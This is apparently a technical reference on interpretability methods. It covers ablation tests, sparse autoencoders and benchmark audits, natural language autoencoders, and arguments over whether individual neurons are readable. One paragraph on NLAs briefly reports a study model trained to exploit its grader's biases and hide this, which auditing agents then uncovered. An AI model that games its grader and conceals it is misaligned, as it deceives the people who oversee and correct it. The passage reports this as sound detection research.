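The main example is the notice that American lenders must send to applicants they reject. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One proposed method splits the joint effect evenly, 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the card use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting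 either of the listed reasons. The even split therefore doesn't show the applicant which single change would help most, though it may be a fair way to assign responsibility.

Suppose two neurons both carry the year, and the model needs only one of them. Ablating either one while keeping the other leaves the answer unchanged, so a test of necessity suggests that neither matters, and a test of sufficiency shows that each is enough. An editor who wants the model to lose the information has to remove both neurons, and can learn this only by ablating them together.

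### Which tests to combine

To detect most of these errors, a tester needs at least two measurements that would disagree if the error were present.

| Possible error | Tests to compare | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| A learned direction works through a dormant pathway | Swap the direction, then the whole layer | Only the direction has an effect |
| Training inflated the effect | Swap the learned part, then the whole state at the same place | The part has the larger effect |
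| The result comes from an unnatural state | Set the unit to zero, then to values it has on other text | The results differ a lot |
| Normalization hides or exaggerates the effect | Ablate with the divisor free, then fixed | The results differ a lot |
| Later layers hide the unit's role | Measure the direct effect, then the total effect | The direct effect is much larger |
| Another unit carries the same information | Ablate each unit alone, then both together | Only the joint ablation has an effect |

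For the neuron described as "years", a reasonable minimum would be to swap its activation between prompts about different years, swap its whole layer's activations in the same way, and ablate the neuron by replacing its activation with values from other text. If all three have the predicted effect on prompts not used to choose the neuron, then a dormant pathway, an inflated effect and an unnatural state are all unlikely explanations. If the swaps work but the ablation does nothing, other units probably also carry the year, and deleting this neuron won't remove the information. Damage to answers unrelated to years still needs a separate test.

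## Do sparse autoencoder features explain a model better than its neurons?

Many neurons fire on several unrelated things, so a short description of one of them can't be accurate. Sparse autoencoders are the most popular attempt to find units that are easier to describe. Unlike neurons, however, their features come from a second network rather than the model itself, so a description can fit a feature perfectly and still miss what the model computes.

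### How an SAE finds its features

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(E x + c)

x̂ = D z + b

E and D are matrices, and c and b are offsets. Each row of E determines when one feature fires, and the matching column of D is the direction that the feature adds. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average, over many tokens, of

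loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, so the SAE does best when it rebuilds each vector from only a few features.

The three concepts in the superposition example have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second concept is present, at strength 2, then x = (−1, 1.73). Neither entry of x stands for a single concept, because both also change when the third concept appears. If an SAE has the three directions as its features, their dot products with x are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns these into (0, 2, 0), from which the decoder reconstructs x. Each concept has its own feature in this SAE, and researchers hope for the same in a real model.

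The penalty also makes the SAE understate how strongly the concept is present, which researchers call shrinkage. If λ is 0.2, the exact activation of 2 gives a loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, but an activation of 1.9 gives a lower loss of 0.1² + 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.39. TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z. In a small artificial model, Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, kept the same features active but let their strengths readjust. The strengths rose by 22.5% in an SAE trained with the penalty and hardly changed in a TopK SAE.

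Neither kind of training rewards features for being understandable to people. The hope that they will be understandable rests on the superposition hypothesis. If a model's activations are sums of a few concept directions, then finding those directions should be the most efficient way to reconstruct the activations.

### The case for SAEs

Researchers first used sparse autoencoders to find features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small transformers, and later teams scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (Korznikov, Galichin et al., *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Interventions give stronger evidence than readable features, which are weak evidence on their own because people also find patterns in random directions.

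Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the model's computation instead of rebuilding one activation. But the new answer came from the original model, so the test did not depend entirely on the imitation.

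The most systematic test covers features tied to a single word, whose expected effect is clear. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features whose output direction closely matches one token's embedding. They removed each feature wherever it was active and recorded the change in that token's score. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and sparse autoencoder, the score fell significantly more than when they removed random features of similar strength.

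Subtracting a vector that resembles a token's embedding may lower that token's score whatever the feature does, which would explain part of this result. When Cho and colleagues compared the features with others that matched an embedding about as well, the difference remained significant in eight of nine settings. The effects were often small, though. Removing a feature for a number lowered the score by 0.52 on average, while removing one for an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.06.

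### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers usually measure reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A good SAE on a mid-sized model reaches about 0.85, but the missing 15% can matter a great deal. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, cites a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE. The model then predicted only as well as one trained with 90% less compute.

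Neurons have no such gap, because the output of an MLP layer is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a constant. However, a full list of the neurons may be long and hard to read.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on them, each with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When every direction was equally common, three of the four types reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none of the true directions. For example, BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens, learned features close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions.

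With more realistic frequencies, where some directions were much rarer than others, the TopK SAE found 43% of the directions and the other SAEs found 7% to 9%, even though explained variance was around 0.71. They recovered almost only the most frequent directions, but the rare concepts may be the important ones for someone planning an edit.

The likely reason is that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors. In a plane, any two directions that aren't parallel can be combined to give every vector, so reconstruction alone isn't enough to identify which pair produced the data. Sparsity is supposed to single out the right dictionary, but in these experiments it mostly didn't.

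### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores if it can't fully learn. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three crippled versions:

- The frozen decoder has random output directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random output directions, but each may move as long as its cosine with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or more, which is an angle of about 37 degrees.
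- The frozen encoder has random input directions, so chance largely decides which text activates each feature. Only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

They then ran the usual tests. They measured interpretability with the detection test, using 50 text sequences that activate each feature and 50 random ones that don't. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how well a classifier does using only that feature.

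The causal editing test starts from a fact such as "Paris is in France". The tester copies selected feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan and whether other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris, stay the same. The score is the average of the results on these two checks.

The best baseline on each test scored close to the full SAE: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But in the BatchTopK results, no single baseline achieved all three scores.

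| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability test depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. The baseline that scored 0.87 has a fully trained encoder, which makes its result less surprising. In the version with a random encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

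The soft-frozen directions aren't quite random either. A vector that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start, so the decoder can still learn something. Korznikov and colleagues checked a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.31. The causal editing score fell only to 0.68, so the decoder needs to learn surprisingly little to reach that score.

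An edit that changes nothing gets a causal editing score of about 0.5, because it fails the first part completely and passes the second. In Llama-3-8B, one baseline collapsed in training and explained none of the variance, yet it still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The frozen decoder's 0.55 on Gemma is therefore poor, while the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is as good as the real SAE's score.

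Sparse probing is probably the easiest test to pass by luck, because almost any concept will correlate with some of the tens of thousands of features.

Full training did help. Across 30 comparisons covering three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30, better sparse probing in 21 and better causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test. An interpretability score of 0.90 is much less impressive compared with a baseline's 0.87 than with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

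### Features of a model that has learned nothing

Another control randomizes the model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had Pythia's weights from before training. In others, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so two occurrences of "dog" had different vectors.

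For the largest model, the features of the trained and random versions got similar interpretability scores on the fuzzing test. The control with random token vectors scored near chance, so the test can detect when there is no structure at all.

The structure that SAEs find in a random network probably comes largely from the text. Most words are rare, and a random network still turns the same word into similar vectors, so an SAE can find a feature for "dog" even if the model has learned nothing about dogs. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks may make their inputs sparser, but they don't reach a conclusion about the cause.

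The features of the trained and random models did differ in what they responded to. In the trained models, features depended less on particular tokens in later layers, whereas in the random models, most features fired on one or a few tokens at every layer. The usual score doesn't reflect this difference because a description like "fires on the word *dog*" is easy to get right.

Other comparisons have found a clearer difference between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues mention one study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess model than in a random one, and another in which interpretability scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In their own results, the gap between trained and random models was also wider for the smallest models. So SAEs pick up some of what training adds, but a high average score on a large language model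 isn't evidence that they have done so there.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. The neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 tests will pass by chance.

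*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem. Its demonstration ran 300 sentences from movie reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Several patterns in the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict this from them. The weak correlations would mostly disappear after a standard correction. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

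The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which has a margin of error and supports a claim only if it outperforms a specific alternative. For the claim that a model has learned to represent sarcasm, one alternative is that the words alone are enough to identify sarcasm. Researchers can test this with a randomized copy of the model. They can also randomize a single block, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained version of the model. These controls are easy to run because researchers can copy and rebuild a network, unlike a brain.

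*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with a random network a low bar. An explanation that passes this test may still be one of several incompatible explanations that fit the data equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. More data of the same kind won't settle which is right. Restricting what counts as an acceptable explanation can help with SAEs, and more targeted interventions can help with ablations.

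### Another seed, another dictionary

An SAE's weights start out random, so training with a different random seed gives a different dictionary of features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a study in which only about 30% of features reappeared when researchers retrained the same SAE with another seed.

The other 70% aren't necessarily wrong. If a model has more concepts than the dictionary has room for, two runs could each find some real ones that the other missed. But the mismatch weakens any claim that a particular feature is a basic part of the model. Two laboratories studying the same model will have the same neurons to work with but may find mostly different features.

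Cho and colleagues found more features tied to single words in larger dictionaries, and Heap and colleagues suspect that features in general become more specific as a dictionary grows.

Bal describes a problem called feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate where it should because a more specific feature activates instead. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for years and another for "1959". Training penalizes active features, so the SAE can reduce the penalty by using only the "1959" feature on that token, with the general meaning of "year" built into its direction. The years feature then doesn't activate on "1959", and deleting it to make the model ignore years will miss that year. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE hasn't solved the problem.

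Bal shows how a feature can even lie exactly along a concept's direction and never fire on that concept. If a model stores two concepts in opposite directions, one feature lies along both, and researchers who ignore the sign when comparing directions will count it as a match for each. But the encoder sets negative values to zero, so the feature fires on only one of the concepts. Ablating the feature when the other concept is present does nothing, although subtracting its direction can still steer the model toward that concept.

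In Bal's artificial model, 2 of the 22 matched features in a good SAE never fired on their concept, compared with 17 of 22 in a bad one. In a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching feature, and the feature for one of those 7 never fired on its concept.

How a team trains its SAEs can also affect whether removing a feature matters. Cho and colleagues removed single-word features and checked whether the word was still easy to read from the same layer, counting it as recovered if its rank among all tokens was at most twice its earlier value. With LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-based models, the word was recovered for 96% to 98% of features, which suggests that other features carried the same information. With GemmaScope, a collection for Google's Gemma models, the figure was 62% to 71% in Gemma 2.

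These collections cover different models, so the SAEs may not be the only cause. But even on the same Gemma models, GemmaScope and BatchTopK features for the same words differed in their effects. Cho and colleagues advise repeating the ablation with the SAE one plans to use.

### Can benchmarks tell a good SAE from a bad one?

Most researchers trying to improve SAEs use SAEBench, a standard set of tests, to check whether a change has helped. Chanin audited six of its tests by running them repeatedly on the same SAE, tracking the scores during training, and checking three of the tests on artificial data with known features.

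Two of the tests failed badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the features most associated with one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms a classifier for that class more than classifiers for other classes. In some versions of the test, the score fell as the SAE trained, as if training made SAEs worse.

Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data where all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the tester removes features associated with gender. On artificial data, this test ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either test.

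The best of the six was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five. But small differences between SAEs were hard to detect even with this test. When Chanin trained four similar SAEs from three seeds each, only seven of 34 measures clearly reflected the design of the SAE, and four of those measured only reconstruction. On several others, the SAE that scored best was different for each seed.

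In the audit, Chanin estimated that two single runs of the ordinary one-feature probing test on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference means much. The random baselines and trained SAEs differ by less than that (0.69 against 0.72). For interpretability the threshold was 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real. Causal editing scores in the baseline study varied by about 0.05 between training seeds, so the difference between 0.73 and 0.72 is too small to matter. These tests therefore don't show that the baselines are equal to trained SAEs, and they are too imprecise to show how much better the trained ones are.

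### Rebuilding a layer from its descriptions

If a set of descriptions captured everything a layer does, someone could discard the layer's activations, reconstruct them from the descriptions, and run the rest of the model as before. EleutherAI tried this with Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with about 131,000 features. Llama 3.1 8B used each feature's description to predict whether the feature was active on the last token of a passage.

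It recognized about 40% of the active features and correctly rejected about 90% of the inactive ones. Only about 50 features are active at a time, so wrongly activating 10% of the rest adds about 13,000 false ones. EleutherAI estimates that the model would have to reject at least 99.9% of the inactive features for the text to stay coherent, and even 99.9% would leave about 130 false activations.

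The descriptions also did not predict well how strongly a feature fired. When EleutherAI gave the predictor the active features and had it estimate only their strength, the estimates had a correlation of between 0.1 and 0.2 with the true values. In preliminary tests, replacing the whole encoder with predictions from text almost completely destroyed the model's performance.

The experiment tests the descriptions and the predictor together, so a better predictor might improve the results. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved them only slightly.

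### Describing a whole activation in prose

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the dictionary with written descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model at Anthropic. The verbalizer receives an activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it, and the reconstructor predicts the vector from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a small reconstruction error. An NLA describes a layer's whole activation vector at one token, so it doesn't assign a role to any single unit.

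Without preparation, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude-written summaries of the text that came before each activation. The reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance after this warm start, and 60% to 80% after further training.

NLAs have helped find the causes of unwanted model behavior. In one test, AI agents investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of the system that graded it and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause of the behavior without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the NLA's text suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with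 untranslated answers.

But the text also contains many false statements, including quotations that don't appear in the prompt. Broad themes are right more often than details. The rate of false statements stayed about the same during training, although the reconstructions improved.

Šekrst and Geld explain why better reconstruction need not make the text more truthful. The reconstructor only has to identify an activation to rebuild it. For example, a text might read, "This state fires on words like *sorry*, and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The first half may be enough to find the right vector, so the second half could be wrong or missing with little effect on the score. Swapping the Texas feature for the California one in Claude Haiku was a better test, because a wrong account of that feature would have predicted the wrong answer.

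An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, showed that an NLA can explain much of the variance even when its text is implausible. Researchers trained one NLA from ordinary Claude summaries and another from summaries that they had asked Claude to fill with false statements. The first ended up explaining 70% of the variance and the second 68%, but when Claude compared the finished texts with the original passages, it judged 99.3% of the second NLA's statements implausible.

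The ordinary NLA wasn't very accurate either. About 21% of its statements were plausible after the warm start, but only 7.6% were at the end of training. The model and the training set were small, and Anthropic's NLAs appear to be considerably more accurate, so these percentages may not apply to them.

Training did remove material that was useless for reconstruction. In another run, the researchers ended every summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, and the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning. A fixed sentence takes up space without helping to distinguish activations, whereas a false statement can help if it depends on the passage in a regular way. The false summaries also usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

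Researchers can also test an NLA's text by intervention. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the NLA's text to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". This supports the claim that the model planned its rhyme, but it doesn't show that the other sentences in the same text are accurate.

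## Are individual neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought neurons were too tangled to study directly. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. If they are right, researchers can describe neurons directly and avoid the autoencoders' reconstruction errors and dictionaries that change with the random seed. Some of the best-known evidence comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products and so benefits if customers believe models are readable.

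The dispute is partly about what causes polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation, so someone can observe that a neuron is polysemantic without attributing this to superposition. For example, a neuron that fires on years and prices might respond to numbers with several digits.

### Were the famous examples misread?

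In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata had earlier started the automated description project at OpenAI that produced the GPT-2 XL descriptions.

That evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car signal there so that later neurons could read it back out. But Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Three concepts can share a plane only if something later in the network reads along each of the three directions, so a combination that nothing reads is not a hidden concept. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit in which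 a feature seems to be stored in unrelated neurons and read back out.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly easy to interpret. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts. This is evidence against the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, since the small versions should then have mixed them most.

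Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. About 90% of these units had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. OpenAI's 2023 project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

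The new percentages depend on judgment, as Cammarata admits. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so its number of jobs depends on how weak an activation counts. A tool also flagged "unrelated jobs" for this neuron, which often turned out to be predictions that the next word was "boat". This explanation may well be correct, but people are good at finding links after the fact. A useful control would pair jobs from different neurons at random and measure how often raters call them related without knowing which neurons the jobs came from.

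Older image networks also provide some evidence against the essay. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to find curve detectors that weren't apparent in single neurons, and to split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. These findings come from the early layers, while Cammarata's architectural explanation concerns the late ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another older image network, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Neither result is much evidence about current language models.

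### Tracing a behavior through neurons

The most careful comparison of neurons with SAE features in language models came before the essay and tested both by intervention. Arora and colleagues asked how many units it takes to reproduce one behavior of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the right verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They measured m, the score of the right verb ("have") minus the score of the wrong one ("has").

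Their method assigns each neuron an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to m.

1. Run the model on a sentence and on a counterpart with the opposite grammatical number ("The secretary near the cars"). Record every neuron's activation on both, treating the same neuron at two token positions as two units.
2. Multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient of m, which is how fast m changes as the activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 3 on one sentence and 1 on the other, and the gradient is 0.5, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.
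3. Average the scores over 300 pairs of sentences and keep the neurons with the highest scores. These form the circuit.
4. On 40 new pairs, set everything outside the circuit to its average activation and check whether the model still picks the right verb.

A gradient describes only very small changes, so it can be badly wrong about a larger one, such as a change from 1 to 3. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points in between. This can be noisy, and it took ten backward passes through the model in this study. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs only one. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as constants while computing the gradient. For example, Swish(2) ≈ 0.88 × 2, so at an input of 2, RelP treats the Swish function as multiplication by 0.88. It also holds the attention weights and the normalization divisor at their current values.

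This leaves the product in each gated neuron. The SwiGLU neuron from the start of this reference had a gate of 1.76 and a second factor of −1, for an activation of −1.76. Tracing the activation back to the input assigns −1.76 through the gate and another −1.76 through the second factor. The total of −3.52 counts the activation twice, so RelP halves the gradient at each product. These simplifications affect only how the method chooses neurons, because the final test runs on the original model.

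The test gives two numbers:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the rest of the model gives 0.2, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. Faithfulness here measures only how well the circuit reproduces the model's behavior, so a circuit could score well even if the descriptions of all its neurons were wrong.

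With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both numbers, which is about as few units as with SAE features. Much of the improvement over earlier work came from using an MLP layer's hidden neurons instead of the entries of its output vector, which earlier comparisons had treated as "neurons". Circuits made of output entries were about 100 times larger than circuits made of hidden neurons. Unlike output entries, each hidden neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, which favors aligning concepts with individual neurons during training.

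The Llama SAEs came from LlamaScope, the collection in which removing a word's feature almost never made the word hard to recover, so they may have been a weak baseline. But neurons also performed similarly to SAE features in two Gemma 2 models with GemmaScope SAEs.

### From Dallas to Austin in 23 neurons

Arora and colleagues then traced how a chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "states". Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

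Scaling the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions of this type. In the audit of GPT-2 XL, by contrast, no single-neuron swap worked. GPT-2 XL is an older model, but the neurons here were also selected differently, by attribution, which picks out neurons that affect the answer.

The method also found neurons for addition that track the sum's last digit, its tens digit, and whether it is even, so it works on tasks other than recalling words.

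The stored descriptions were less impressive. One important neuron in the verb task fires on plural nouns in several languages, and the words that activate it include "EVs" and a Russian adjective form. Its automatic description for those activations begins "words indicating qualities or categories". Arora and colleagues discovered its role by reading the texts that activate it most. A patient reader can therefore work out what a neuron does even when its label in the database that an editor would search is misleading.

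Their circuits are also incomplete as explanations. They removed 12 neurons by hand because these were active in every dataset and at many token positions, and so seemed uninformative about any specific task. In the verb task, they had to keep about 100,000 connections between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

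### Modes and simulated firings

Goodfire's more technical case for neurons is *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studies the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest of these neurons' activations (7.8%) and set the others to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

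They concluded that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found instead that a neuron's influence is fairly even across inputs, but it studied other networks. If most of the influence does come from extreme activations, a description based on them omits less than critics have feared.

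Tigges and colleagues next grouped each neuron's firings by computational role. They traced which earlier neurons caused each firing and which later neurons used the result, then clustered firings with similar circuits into "modes". Texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the model processes them in the same way. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They say that some neurons really are polysemantic but have few modes.

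AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in several ways.

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether a judge model can tell from the description if the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | How much of the damage from ablation activations predicted from the description can repair | 73% of the repairable damage |
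| Input synthesis | Whether a model can use the description to write text that activates the neuron | Stronger firing than anywhere in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The detection score is the least convincing, because random texts rarely reveal that a description is too broad. For the Colorado neuron, "US states" would probably score almost as well as "Colorado" unless the test included passages about Utah or Nebraska.

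The simulation score is much better evidence, because it gives more weight to errors that affect the model. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best possible simulation would remove 0.008 of that increase. A score of 73% means the simulated activations remove about 0.006. But the simulation predicts only when and how strongly the neuron fires, and the model's own weights supply what the neuron then writes, so a good score doesn't show that the description would predict the effect of an edit. The score also covers only strong firings.

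### The neuron that adds "John"

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, focuses more on what neurons write. It answers three common objections to reading individual neurons: that they fire on unrelated inputs, that the representation of a concept changes between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

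A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the residual stream both when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, traditionally identified as John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. Its automatic description, from the Transluce database, doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the J-lens. A lens translates a vector inside the model into tokens, as the calculation with "war" and "peace" did earlier.

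The John neuron's activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so the neuron subtracts its output vector w and promotes the same tokens as −w. Someone who looked at w without checking the sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses the name.

In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The John neuron passes this test even though it helps with two unrelated facts, because it doesn't contribute both concepts at once. The result therefore supports the view that neurons have coherent outputs, but it doesn't show that each neuron belongs to one topic. Reading outputs as concepts could also miss some functions, such as the attention roles that Liu and Deng found.

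Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers to check whether representations change between layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

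### Why superposition might be somewhere else

Linda Linsefors gives a theoretical reason to expect neurons to be easier to read than the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), she argues that transformers compress features in the stream but not in their MLP neurons. The stream needs compression more. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 458,752 neurons all write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. Superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved.

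Linsefors also cites VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks an MLP's weights into parts. It found fewer active parts than there are neurons, whereas superposition in the neurons would suggest more. This evidence is indirect because it depends on whether VPD finds the right parts.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from the opposite premise, that neurons are polysemantic and contribute to several features depending on context. Its introduction also raises a problem that would remain even if each neuron represented a single feature. Because so many units share the residual stream, two units can appear strongly connected in the weights even if they are never active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Turner, Wu and Batson saw many feature-to-feature connections that went unused across millions of tokens. So even if each neuron is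 easy to read, its weights may be misleading about which other neurons it affects.

### Larger models need more neurons

Goodfire's figure of 320 neurons comes from one model, so a group writing as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). The group measured how many neurons, counted across all layers, a model has to keep for each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%.

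In dense models, which use every MLP for every token, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew, but the number needed rose. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew about 36-fold, so the number needed grew about 20-fold (36 × 21.5 / 37.9).

| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
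| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

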